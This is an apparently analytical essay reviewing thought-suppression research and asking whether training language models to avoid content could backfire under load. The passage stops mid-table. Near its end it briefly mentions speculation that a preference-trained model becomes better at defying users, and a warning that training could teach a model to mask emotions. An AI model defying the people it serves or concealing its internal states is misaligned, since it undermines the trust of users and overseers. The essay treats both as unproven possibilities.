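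The account is less able to explain what happens during suppression. *Taming the white bear* points out that people typically fail at times while they are still suppressing a thought, as well as afterwards. The student can't infer anything from the difficulty until she has experienced it, so her first failures must have another cause. The account also doesn't easily explain why hurried people say a forbidden word more often than people who are trying to think of it, since they can blame the time pressure for their failures.

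The two theories could both be right about different effects, with monitoring causing immediate enhancement and a mistaken inference causing some of the rebound. If so, a counterpart to immediate enhancement in a language model would require two processes that load affects unequally, while a counterpart to the rebound would require something that functions like a person drawing conclusions about her own wishes.

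## How well the effects have replicated

Psychologists began to repeat and vary the white-bear experiment soon after 1987, with conflicting results. Merckelbach, Muris and colleagues asked in the title of a 1991 paper whether the rebound was "instruction dependent". Two years later, Rutledge, Hollenberg and Hancock argued that it depended on differences between individuals. Kelly and Nauta asked people to suppress their most frequent intrusive thought, and found no significant difference between suppression and expression. *Taming the white bear* suggests that people may be well practised at avoiding thoughts like these, whereas a white bear is new to them.

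The studies also differed in design. In 1991, Clark and colleagues objected to the original design, in which the two groups did the expression task at different points. Some later experimenters gave both groups the expression task last. Others followed a single group through baseline, suppression and rebound phases, with no separate comparison group.

*Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals* (Purdon and Clark, 2001) reports one of the larger single studies. Purdon and Clark randomly assigned 219 people to suppress or not suppress a neutral, obsessional or positive thought. Even this sample gives only about 36 people per combination of thought and instruction. They found no paradoxical effect for obsessional thoughts, although most earlier studies of such thoughts in healthy people had found one.

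### Putting the studies on one scale

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Some experiments count bell rings and others measure time in milliseconds, so the analyst first converts each result to a common scale. The usual scale in this research is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary.

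In an experiment in *Taming the white bear*, students tried not to think of a white bear and ticked a sheet of paper whenever they did. Under the standard instruction, those who also had to remember a nine-digit number averaged 6.00 ticks in five minutes, and those with a one-digit number averaged 3.19. Dividing the difference of 2.81 by the standard deviation of about 3.2 gives a d of 0.88. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the counts follow a bell curve, the average student with nine digits had more bear thoughts than about 81% of the students with one.

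The first of three meta-analyses, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression: a meta-analysis of controlled studies* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a "small to moderate" rebound. Its size varied with the kind of thought and how experimenters measured it. People with clinical diagnoses did not show a larger rebound than others, but few of the studies included them.

In *Psychopathology and thought suppression*, Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012) looked more closely at mental disorders and found that differences between clinical and non-clinical samples were typically small. During suppression, the thought came back somewhat less often in people with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder than in non-clinical samples. This fits poorly with the idea that such people have obsessions because suppression backfires unusually badly for them.

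Neither meta-analysis found immediate enhancement. On average, people who were suppressing a target thought had it less often than the comparison groups did. Wang and colleagues considered this conclusion misleading because neither team had calculated a separate average for suppression under cognitive load, the only condition in which Wegner's theory predicts the effect.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

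Wang and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2018 and found 31 that met their criteria, published between 1987 and 2015. They left out groups that were told to think about a single distracter, such as the red Volkswagen, because that instruction resembles concentration more than suppression. The 31 studies gave 83 effect sizes. A positive d means the suppression group thought about the target more than a group told to concentrate on it.

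| When measured | Load during suppression | Effects | People | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | Yes | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | No | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| After suppression | Yes | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

The confidence interval is the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes zero, the average is not significantly different from zero.

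The −1.38 is a very large difference. The average suppressor without load had fewer target thoughts than about 92% of the people concentrating on the target. A large gap is unsurprising, since one group was trying to avoid the thought and the other was trying to have it, but it confirms that people can usually suppress a thought for a few minutes when they have nothing else to do.

Under cognitive load, the effect changes sign to a d of 0.34, which means the average suppressor scores above about 63% of the concentrators, where 50% would mean no difference. This meets Wang and colleagues' definition of immediate enhancement and is the main evidence across studies for Wegner's central prediction.

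The rebound is smaller, averaging 0.19 across all 41 effects measured after suppression, which puts the average former suppressor above about 58% of former concentrators. Wang and colleagues found that it occurs regardless of load, but this finding depends on only three effects under load, from 81 people. The interval for those three runs from a large reversal to a large rebound. The load and no-load averages did not differ significantly, but with so few data even a big difference could have gone undetected, and Wang and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable. Whether load changes the rebound is therefore an open question, and any argument that assumes it doesn't is weak.

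### Is there a rebound at all?

An effect of 0.19 is very hard to detect in experiments of the usual size. The rebound comparisons in the 2020 analysis averaged about 40 people each. If the true effect is 0.19, an experiment with two groups of 20 will reach significance less than one time in ten, and an 80% chance requires about 435 people in each group. Most of the failed replications therefore provide little evidence about whether the rebound exists.

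Successful replications are also hard to interpret. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to be significant, so any study that small that finds a significant rebound will overestimate a true effect of 0.19 more than threefold. The 1987 result is a d of about 0.77. If journals prefer significant results, these overestimates get published while null results go unpublished, and the average effect across published studies is too high.

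Analysts look for this distortion, called small-study bias, by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects. They fit a line through the results and use it to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. Wang and colleagues used two versions of this method. PET (the precision-effect test) relates each effect to its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and PEESE (the precision-effect estimate with standard error) relates it to the square of the standard error. PET gave −0.18 for the rebound, a significant effect in the opposite direction, and PEESE gave −0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. The rule that Wang and colleagues followed favours PEESE in this case, so their corrected estimate shows no significant rebound.

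Wang and colleagues do not conclude that there is no rebound. Both corrections assume that every study estimates the same underlying effect, and they become unreliable when studies differ a lot. In this analysis, an estimated 72% of the variation between rebound results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Perhaps only some thoughts rebound, in which case an average near zero could hide a real effect.

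Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, is more sceptical. She reports that the rebound effect was reversed in 18% of the cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 one, and suggests that it may be an artefact of publication bias. But the 46% figure fits a weak and variable rebound about as well as it fits none. If suppression had no after-effect, about half of all comparisons would be reversed by chance. A true effect of 0.19 in groups of 20 would still produce reversals more than a quarter of the time, and real differences between studies would add to them.

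It is also unknown how long a rebound would last. Experimenters have generally measured it for as long as the suppression period lasted, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rebound persists beyond the first ten minutes.

### Load, or the way of measuring?

The finding that suppression works without load holds after correction, though PEESE shrinks the effect from −1.38 to −0.53. For enhancement under load, the test showed no sign of small-study bias, but with seven effects it would probably detect only the most severe bias. The corrected estimates are larger than the original 0.34. PEESE gives 0.52, which is significant, and PET gives 0.64, which is not. Wang and colleagues cite a rule that PET should be used when it is not significant, and by that rule the corrected evidence for enhancement under load is too imprecise to rule out zero.

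The seven effects also come from a small set of studies. Wang and colleagues cite only four papers when they describe how experimenters imposed load. One reports Wegner and Erber's word-association and colour-naming experiments, and in the others people memorised numbers or tolerated pain. Some unpublished experiments from Wegner's laboratory also supported the effect, but Wang and colleagues could not get enough data to include them.

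Most of the studies did not vary load themselves, so the gap of 1.73 between the two averages comes mainly from comparing studies that used load with studies that didn't, which also differ in other ways. According to Wang and colleagues, the experiments that found enhancement under load mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times in colour naming. The only one that did not find it, by Magee and Zinbarg, asked people to report their thoughts.

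Wang and colleagues suspect that people under-report thoughts they are supposed to avoid, which would make self-reports too insensitive to show the effect. But the indirect measures may also detect something other than thoughts. Niczyporuk points out that researchers often don't check whether these measures correlate with self-reports, and that when they do check, they don't always find the expected correlation.

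*Taming the white bear* provides some evidence that load matters for self-reported thoughts, since load raised the number of ticks from 3.19 to 6.00 under the standard instruction. However, all 108 students in that experiment were suppressing, so the rise could be a lapse in suppression rather than an ironic effect.

The rise also depended on the wording. Other students got the same instruction but were told they could think of the bear if they had to. They averaged 3.19 ticks with nine digits and 2.77 with one, so load made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that a flat prohibition provokes reactance, which people under load have little attention left to resist. Ironic process theory doesn't obviously predict this result, because both groups were trying to avoid the bear and so should have been monitoring for it. However, in a larger follow-up sample, people who had permission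 to think of the bear said they tried somewhat less hard to avoid it.

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, question whether these experiments test load at all. Someone who has to suppress a word, listen for prompts and produce associations keeps switching between tasks. Each switch interrupts suppression, and returning to an interrupted task also impairs performance. On their account, a demand that required no switching might not bring the thought back. They also note that the original instruction told students to ring the bell "every time" they thought of a bear, which may have led them to expect failure. Their article is an opinion piece in favour of using suppression in therapy and reports no new experiment on load. An experimenter could test the switching explanation by comparing a load that people carry continuously, such as a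 steady pain, with one that keeps interrupting them.

### More than whom?

Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppression with concentration. They argue that both are efforts towards a goal, so both can fail and produce the opposite of what the person intended, whereas someone free to think about anything has no goal to fail at. On this view, a comparison with free thought would leave out the part of the ironic effect that comes from people failing to concentrate under load.

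This makes it hard to tell from the 0.34 whether suppression backfires. Suppose busy people given no instruction about bears think of one five times in five minutes. If busy suppressors also think of one five times and busy concentrators only four, d is positive, although suppression did no harm. If the suppressors instead think of one eight times and the concentrators fifteen, d is negative, although the suppressors thought of bears more often than people given no instruction.

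Comparing suppression with free thought shows whether a person would have been better off not trying to suppress the thought. A developer who trains a chatbot to avoid a stereotype faces the same practical question, because the alternative is to leave the model as it was, not to train it to voice the stereotype as often as possible. The concentration control is better suited to testing Wegner's theory, which covers both trying to suppress a thought and trying to concentrate on it.

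Whether a study finds an ironic effect can depend on the choice of control. *Suppressing thoughts of evaluation while being evaluated* (Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth, 2014) used both controls. In the first experiment, 32 students spent five minutes thinking about whatever they liked and made a mark whenever they thought of evaluation. Half of them were also told to avoid such thoughts. The suppressors made 9.47 marks on average and the others 4.82 (d = 0.83, p = 0.03). Slepian and colleagues chose this control because a group told to think about evaluation would surely have made more marks than the suppressors. Compared with that group, the suppressors would have been counted as successful.

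The result is immediate enhancement without added load, which Wegner's theory doesn't predict. Priming by mention can't easily explain it, because both groups' instructions named the target. But the experiment was small, and the suppressors' counts varied about three times as much as the others', so a few people with very high counts may have produced much of the difference. Students also decided for themselves what "evaluation" meant, and those trying to suppress it may have counted more thoughts as evaluation. Other research without load tends to find fewer target thoughts during suppression, and Niczyporuk treats reports of the opposite as exceptions.

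Slepian and colleagues explain the enhancement by extending Förster and Liberman's motivational account from the rebound to the suppression period. In a second experiment, 30 students suppressed thoughts of evaluation for five minutes. Those told beforehand that difficulty would show a motivation to think about evaluation made 9.00 marks on average, while those told that it would come from the situation made 5.06. Experimenters rarely control what people blame for the difficulty, so this might account for some of the disagreement between studies.

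Slepian and colleagues' third experiment had a concentration control group, a cognitive load and a colour-naming measure, which made it eligible for the 2020 meta-analysis. This time, suppressing thoughts of evaluation did not make them more accessible. Slepian and colleagues attribute this to the task, which felt like a test and so gave people something outside themselves to blame. The result is difficult to compare with their first experiment because the control group and measure were different.

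### Replications since 2015

The newest study in the 2020 meta-analysis dates from 2015, so almost all of the studies were done before preregistration became common in psychology. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or pick the analysis that gives the most favorable one. Wang and colleagues called for large preregistered studies of both effects, with several laboratories following the same procedure.

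A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no such replication of either effect. Niczyporuk's December 2025 review describes one registered multi-site project on suppression, but that project uses a different task, in which people practise not recalling a word they have learned. For enhancement under load, she still relies on the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues.

The closest attempt to repeat one of the original rebound experiments is a bachelor's thesis, *A Replication of the White Bear Experiment* (Stefanova, 2025), which set out to repeat the work on mood by Wenzlaff and colleagues with a white whale instead of a bear. Among 42 participants, Stefanova found no significant difference in whale thoughts between suppression and expression. If the true rebound is near 0.19, a sample of that size would almost always be too small to detect it. People with a larger working memory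 had more whale thoughts during the initial suppression, although under Wegner's theory spare capacity should help people suppress a thought.

Niczyporuk concludes that research has not convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects of suppression. That is a fair reading for the rebound, whose average effect is small and does not survive correction. The average effect is larger for enhancement under load, but it has had little testing. A better test would give people with and without load one of three instructions (suppress, concentrate or think freely) and measure reported thoughts and reaction times. It would need about 135 people in each of the six groups, or just over 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 between two groups. That is more than twice as many people as took part in all the comparisons behind the current estimate.

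## What happens when people practise avoidance

Students in the white-bear experiments spend five minutes trying to avoid a thought they have probably never tried to avoid before. A chatbot trained not to voice a stereotype has had far more practice, and its prompt contains no reminder. It is closer to a teacher who swears among friends but has not sworn in class for twenty years. She gets no reminder before each lesson, and she may no longer have to try.

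Ironic process theory applies less to the teacher than to the student, because both of its processes start with a decision to avoid something. A teacher who avoids swearing without deciding to may have no effortful search that mental load could interrupt, and no monitoring process that keeps swear words ready. It is hard to find out whether practice has this effect. Niczyporuk points out that current methods are poorly suited to studying the long-term, habitual blocking of thoughts. The available evidence comes from people who practised for an hour or for three days, and from comparisons between people who may have practised for years.

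### Learning not to remember

Most research on practised stopping uses the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, presented as a possible laboratory model of repression. It has three stages:

1. A person learns several dozen pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach".
2. She sees the first word of a pair on its own. For some pairs, she has to recall the partner. For others, she has to keep "roach" out of mind while she looks at "ordeal". The same words come round again and again, up to 16 times each in some experiments. A third set of pairs, the baseline, does not appear at this stage.
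3. In a test she does not expect, she tries to recall all the partners, including those she has been avoiding.

Experimenters can run the final test with the original cue ("ordeal") or with a new one ("insect, r…"). If practice only weakened the link between "ordeal" and "roach", recall should fall only with the original cue. If practice made "roach" itself harder to recall, recall should fall with both cues.

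Anderson and Green reported that avoided words became harder to recall, and that the loss grew with the number of times people had avoided them. This effect, called suppression-induced forgetting, is the opposite of a rebound. It persisted when people had an incentive to recall the words accurately, so they were probably not just withholding words they remembered. Anderson and Green concluded that avoidance acts on the memory itself.

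The forgetting is modest even in successful experiments. In one experiment reported in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition*, people recalled 74.9% of the avoided words and 83.2% of the baseline words when they saw the original cues. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) pooled 500 effects from 120 studies and found an average d of roughly 0.20 to 0.40. Recall of avoided words was about 6 percentage points lower than baseline with the original cue, and 5 to 6 points lower with a new one. At that rate, someone who avoided 12 words would forget less than one extra word on average.

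Their analysis also found that people forgot more after more repetitions, at least when tested with the original cue, and that they forgot more for personal memories and worries than for words or pictures. In some studies, people were told to think of a substitute for the avoided word. This increased forgetting with the original cue but reduced it with a new one, as one would expect if the substitute became associated with "ordeal" and interfered with recalling "roach" from that cue, without making "roach" harder to recall from other cues.

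The meta-analysis is a preprint, and Anderson is one of its many authors, so it is not an independent check on his claim. However, Niczyporuk notes that most of its tests gave no sign of publication bias. Research on the rebound has a worse record on publication bias.

Some attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues tried three times without success in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, ran a preregistered replication with 150 adults over video calls. Participants learned 54 word pairs until they had recalled each one correctly, then avoided thinking of the partner word in 12 of the pairs, 12 times each. With the original cues, they recalled 78.6% of the avoided words and 79.1% of the baseline words (d = 0.03). With new cues, they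 recalled 72.8% and 73.9% (d = 0.06). Practising recall did improve memory, as participants recalled 97.8% of the words they had practised.

The confidence intervals in the replication reach 0.20 for the original cues and 0.24 for the new ones, so they overlap only with the bottom of the range from the meta-analysis. Wiechert and colleagues caution that running the task online may have affected the results. Their participants also had to learn all the pairs, whereas Anderson and Green's had to learn only half, and well-learned words may be harder to forget. Failure to follow the instructions is a less likely explanation, because the 63 people who reported perfect compliance also showed almost no forgetting (d = 0.05 with the original cues).

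Practised stopping therefore causes either a little forgetting or none, perhaps depending on the procedure. Neither the meta-analysis nor the replication suggests that it makes the avoided words easier to recall, as a rebound would in this task.

### Training people to suppress their fears

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, used the same method on fears, which matter more to people than learned words like "roach". During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries listed future events that they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about, and gave each event a reminder word and a key detail. Mamat and Anderson then randomly assigned 61 of them to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.

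Training took place over three days. When a reminder appeared in red, participants had to look at it for four seconds without imagining the event, and they did this 36 times for each event. Each participant's baseline was eight similar events that they neither suppressed nor imagined. Participants who suppressed fears rated their success at 2.7 out of 5 in the first session and 4.5 by the end.

Immediately after training, people recalled fewer key details of suppressed events than of baseline events (p = 0.005), and the suppressed events had lost more vividness (p = 0.01). A few people could rebound even if the group improved on average, so Mamat and Anderson also counted those whose fears were stronger than before training. The table gives the counts for the 61 people who suppressed fears.

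| Change since before training | Suppressed fears | Baseline fears |
|---|---|---|
| More vivid, straight after training | 6 | 5 |
| More anxiety, straight after training | 15 | 15 |
| More vivid, after three months | 14 | 21 |

If suppression caused a rebound, more people should have got worse on the fears they suppressed than on those they left alone. In every count, at most one more person got worse on the suppressed fears. But with numbers as small as 6 and 5, training could have doubled a small risk without the study detecting it.

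After three months, the extra forgetting had worn off, and people recalled suppressed and baseline events equally well. The suppressed fears had not become more vivid than the others either. This is some evidence against a delayed rebound, but most people had not stopped suppressing, as 82% said they had continued to suppress the fears from their training without being told to. The tests also differed from white-bear experiments in measuring recall, vividness and anxiety rather than how often a thought comes to mind.

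Mamat and Anderson were mainly interested in mental health. After training, the group that suppressed fears had improved more overall than the group that suppressed neutral events (p = 0.045), and its risk of worsening depression was 57% lower. The overall advantage had disappeared by three months, but the group that suppressed fears was still less depressed than before training, and people who began with high anxiety still tended to improve more. Because both groups practised suppression, the study doesn't show how either would have fared without training. But its results don't support the concern that suppressing distressing thoughts makes people worse.

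Mamat and Anderson attribute the missing rebound to a difference between the two tasks. A student told to avoid thinking of a white bear must keep the bear in mind to know what to avoid. In the think/no-think task, participants are told to stop whatever the reminder would bring to mind, without the instruction naming the target. This resembles the difference between instructed and trained avoidance in a chatbot.

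The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Niczyporuk objects that people usually manage to avoid the white bear while they are trying, even though the instruction names it. The tasks also differ in other ways. In the white bear task, people suppress one thought continuously for several minutes, while in the think/no-think task they suppress a dozen or so, for a few seconds at a time. An experimenter could separate these explanations by naming the target in the instructions for half the people in a think/no-think experiment.

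### Stereotypes and years of practice

Three days is still much shorter than the teacher's twenty years. Experimenters can't assign people to decades of practice, but they can compare people who are likely to differ in it. For example, they can compare people who have spent much of their lives trying not to apply stereotypes with people who haven't.

In 1994, Macrae and colleagues found that stereotypes rebounded after people suppressed them. They showed people a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life, telling some of them to avoid stereotypes. When everyone then described a second skinhead without that instruction, those who had suppressed the stereotype used it more than the others. Monteith and colleagues later found a smaller rebound in people low in prejudice.

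Practice could explain the difference. A person who has long avoided stereotypes may do it with little effort and have other ways of describing people ready to use. But people low in prejudice may instead have a weaker tendency to stereotype, which would leave less to rebound. Förster and Liberman's motivational account offers a third explanation, that someone confident she isn't prejudiced is less likely to take a stray stereotype as a sign that she wants to think that way. Comparing people who already differ in their attitudes can't rule out any of these explanations.

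Research on trauma has a similar problem. Niczyporuk describes a study by Hulbert and Anderson in which people with more traumatic experiences showed more suppression-induced forgetting. Hulbert and Anderson suggested that these people had trained themselves by pushing away bad memories for years. But all the participants were healthy, so the sample may have left out people whose traumas had overwhelmed their ability to suppress memories. People with psychological disorders generally show weaker forgetting in this task, even though they too have often spent years trying to keep thoughts out.

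In Wegner's sentence-completion experiment, trying not to be sexist led people to give more sexist completions under time pressure, regardless of how prejudiced they were. The experiment measured immediate enhancement under load, whereas Monteith and colleagues studied rebound, so the results don't contradict each other. But knowing that a person answers well when calm, or shows no rebound, may not help much in predicting how she will answer in a hurry.

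### When a habit becomes deliberate again

Wegner set out his fragile automaticity hypothesis in the summary of a project funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, which the grant database Grantome reproduces. He argued that mental control, like any skill, should improve with rehearsal and eventually become automatic, at which point it might no longer produce ironic effects. But a person who remembers that she is trying to control her mind could bring those effects back.

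Suppose a school inspector tells the teacher, just before a lesson, not to swear. She now has to do deliberately what she had been doing automatically. On Wegner's theory, the new intention would start the monitoring process, and a difficult class could provide the mental load. Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory* applies the same idea to choking under pressure, in which a practised movement becomes deliberate and loses the protection of being automatic.

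The project was meant to test the hypothesis in two ways, by having people rehearse mental control in the laboratory and by studying groups likely to have practised it for years. A limited search for the hypothesis by name found no published test, although Wegner may have reported relevant results under another description. Until one is found, the hypothesis is a reasonable extension of his theory without direct evidence.

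The sentence-completion result loosely fits this idea. People without sexist attitudes might normally avoid sexist remarks out of habit, and the instruction not to be sexist might have made them try to do so deliberately. But Wegner and his colleagues did not measure how much practice anyone had, and the result can be explained about as well by priming, since the instruction itself mentioned sexism.

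A proper test would train people for several days to avoid a target, then remind only half of them that they are supposed to avoid it. Half of each group would also work under cognitive load, and an untrained group under the same load would serve as the comparison. The hypothesis predicts that load will make the target appear more often than it does in the untrained group, mainly among people who received the reminder. Load should have little effect on those who did not, because a fully automatic habit needs little capacity.

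### What to expect from a habit

The think/no-think results suggest that practised avoidance mostly restrains a tendency without removing it. Even where suppression-induced forgetting occurs, people can still recall most of the avoided words when asked. The teacher has presumably not forgotten any swear words, so her habit could still fail, and a lapse is more likely than a rebound. In Mamat and Anderson's study, the extra forgetting disappeared within three months, and recall returned to the baseline without exceeding it.

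Load should make lapses more likely, at least while avoidance still takes effort. Niczyporuk cites think/no-think studies in which people suppressed less well when they had a second task, were tired from a long session or had slept badly. The participants were still following an instruction to suppress, so the studies do not show how load affects a habit that no longer needs an instruction. If practice makes avoidance take less effort, a well-established habit should withstand load better than a new one.

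A practised habit of avoidance may also fail when a new cue points to the same target. Anderson and Green's account implies that the habit will hold, because practice has made the target itself harder to recall. If practice mainly attaches a substitute to familiar cues, the habit should weaken when the cues change. The meta-analysis supports some transfer to new cues, but less when people practise with a substitute. A chatbot trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers also has a substitute, the chosen answer.

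This evidence gives weaker support for an ironic effect. Stereotypes rebounded after a single short attempt to suppress them, but practised stopping has not produced a rebound on average. Wegner's hypothesis allows for an ironic effect when someone turns the habit back into a deliberate effort. If the same held for language models, the concern would be a model that is trained to avoid a stereotype and is then also instructed in the prompt to avoid it.

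## The argument from people to trained models, premise by premise

Ironic process theory holds that a busy person may think of a white bear more often because she is trying not to. Several writers have applied parts of this explanation to language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* suggests that a model has to activate a concept internally to obey a ban on it, which may make the concept more likely. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that a model keeps checking for an answer it has to hide. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* offers a similar idea as one possible interpretation of its results.

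These works all deal with bans in the prompt, and none gives the full argument from training to an ironic effect under load. The version below is a reconstruction:

1. Training a model to avoid a target leaves the tendency to produce it in place.
2. To avoid the target, the model relies on a process that detects it.
3. Another process steers the output towards something else.
4. Steering draws on a limited resource, and detection does not.
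5. Load uses up that resource.
6. Under load, therefore, the target appears more often than if the model had never been trained to avoid it.

Detection corresponds to Wegner's monitoring process, and steering to his operating process. But the conclusion does not follow from the five premises. If steering fails while the tendency is intact, the behaviour should return only to its untrained rate, which is a lapse rather than a rebound. For the behaviour to exceed that rate, detection must itself make the target more likely. Wegner's theory includes this step, because watching for thoughts of a bear primes them, and the argument about models needs it as an additional premise.

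Whether training leaves the tendency in place is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between training methods. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representations intact and teach the model to mask them, but it does not show this experimentally. The other premises depend more on how transformers work.

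### Does avoidance need a detector?

A model can't follow the instruction "do not mention elephants" without processing the word "elephants". *Literature Review*, a blog post about *Don't Think of the White Bear*, therefore calls the paper's results almost tautological. The objection is fair if the claim is only that the model represents the forbidden concept. Wegner's monitoring process, however, keeps checking for the unwanted thought after the person has understood the instruction.

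Peng and colleagues report evidence that looks more like continued watching. They studied a way of producing training data in which a model sees a question and its answer, then writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. The model may merely justify the answer it was given. A common remedy is to tell it, "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." The model sees the answer with or without this instruction, so priming by mention should be about the same either way.

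To measure how much the answer influences the reasoning, they used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the reasoning, $R_{<t}$ the part of the reasoning before token $t$, and $H$ the entropy. The score is the average drop in uncertainty about the next token when the model's input includes the answer.

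With 5,000 examples per condition, the instruction slightly reduced the overlap in wording between reasoning and answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a rescaled measure, but raised the influence score from 47.5 to 52.5. A more threatening version raised the influence score to 52.7. The score fell to 33.3 when the model instead wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio", and then followed it. Peng and colleagues attribute the rise to ironic monitoring, which the outline makes unnecessary.

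The result could also have an explanation other than a monitor. A model that must withhold an answer until the end must still write reasoning that leads to it, and that reasoning may depend on the answer throughout without any check on individual words. Other language models also rated 500 examples for how much the reasoning depended on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the reasoning slightly more dependent with the instruction than without it, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly less. The answer's wording appeared less often in the reasoning, so the output showed no ironic effect. The experiment did not vary load.

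There is less reason to expect a detector in trained avoidance. After preference training, a chatbot trained not to voice a stereotype has no rejected answer to compare with its own. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes a helpful answer more likely must make some others less likely. These may include the stereotype, even if nothing in the model detects stereotypes.

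Some trained avoidance does need a form of detection. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but will explain how to build a shed, has to tell the two requests apart. But it could do this by recognising the dangerous request, without checking its own output the way Wegner's monitoring process checks a person's thoughts.

### From detecting a target to producing it

Suppose a trained model has a detector. When the target is present or likely, some activations carry that information. Later layers can use it to raise or lower the target's probability, so detection alone doesn't determine whether the model becomes more likely to produce the target.

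*Don't Think of the White Bear* cites an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that lowers the probability of certain tokens. If a head does this by attending to the forbidden word in the prompt, a single operation both detects the target and steers away from it, so load could not disable the steering while detection continued. If load disrupted the head, the result would be a lapse.

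Training also works against a detector that makes the target more likely. If detecting a stereotype raised its probability on the training questions, training would tend to adjust the weights until the effect was gone. An ironic effect could still occur, but mostly on prompts that look very different from the training questions, which could include heavily loaded prompts.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* proposes that if a ban in the prompt had a full ironic effect, probes would detect the concept inside the model more easily when the prompt forbids a white bear than when it asks for one. The experiments did not consistently show this. The paper suggests that more demanding tasks might produce a stronger effect, but it did not test any.

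A model could also show an ironic effect without a monitor. *What is the Waluigi Effect?* describes an argument by Cleo Nardo about an online forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants. Someone who reads the rule will expect users to discuss pink elephants later, because people seldom write such a rule unless somebody has already discussed them or is likely to. A language model learns to predict text, so it may learn the same pattern and continue a ban with a violation. Load has no special role in this explanation, so an increase that appears without load would fit this explanation better than Wegner's theory.

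The same page extends the idea to training, suggesting that a model trained to serve people's preferences also becomes better at defying them. This would be a reason to expect an ironic effect from trained avoidance, but the page presents the claim only as a possibility.

### What could a transformer run out of?

A standard transformer has no reserve of effort that a second task could use up. For a given length of context, it performs the same amount of computation on every token, whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof. It does not tire over a long conversation, and no component stops running because another is in use. If a model has a steering process, that process runs on every token.

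Load might still interfere with steering in other ways. One possibility involves attention, which divides a fixed total among the positions in the text. If an attention head gives position $i$ a score of $s_i$, the share of attention for that position is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and the shares always add up to one. Suppose the word "not" in a ban scores 4 points higher than every other token. With 50 other tokens in the context, it gets 52% of the head's attention. With 1,000 others, it gets 5%. Longer text can therefore dilute a ban. But if training has taught the head to score the word 10 points higher than the rest, its share is still 96% with 1,000 other tokens. Dilution is more of a threat to instructed avoidance, because trained avoidance has no ban in the prompt to dilute.

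Depth is another limit. A model with 32 layers has only 32 successive processing stages before it must produce probabilities for the next token. Steering can't begin until detection has happened, so if a confusing prompt delayed detection until a late layer, too few layers might remain to change the output. This would harm steering more than detection, as the argument requires, but it is speculative. The limit also matters less for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can spread the work over many tokens.

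Long contexts also cause interference, because irrelevant text competes with relevant text for influence on the answer. This interference could disrupt detection as easily as steering. The basic design of a transformer gives no general reason to expect load to weaken steering but not detection, so an experiment would have to show that it does.

### What researchers have counted as load

*Don't Think of the White Bear* defines load as the amount of distracting text, up to 1,024 tokens, between the ban and the point where the researchers measure the forbidden word's probability. The main measure uses the 5% of cases with the most distracting text as the baseline, assuming that the ban has faded there and the word is close to its natural probability. Under that assumption, load removes the effect of the ban. In Wegner's theory, load should instead push the target above its natural level.

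Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of load in one benchmark, CogLoadBench. They started from cognitive load theory, an account of human learning that separates the difficulty of a task (intrinsic load) from the difficulty added by its presentation (extraneous load). Their benchmark keeps the question and the correct answer the same and varies five features of the prompt:

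- **Distractor quantity:** how many other problems surround the one to solve.
- **Distractor similarity:** how closely those problems resemble it.
- **Task interference:** whether the model must also do a second task.
- **Discontinuity:** whether the statements are out of order.
- **Underspecification:** whether the model must work out a reference, such as "the first person mentioned" in place of a name.

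They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights on 200 problems per condition. The problems were maths word problems, chains of events in which one thing turns into another, and analogies in which the model had to infer a rule for changing a code. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
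| 50 problems instead of 1 (20 for analogies) | −14.0 | −14.7 | −37.2 |
| Similar distractors instead of dissimilar ones | −8.1 | +4.0 | −31.3 |
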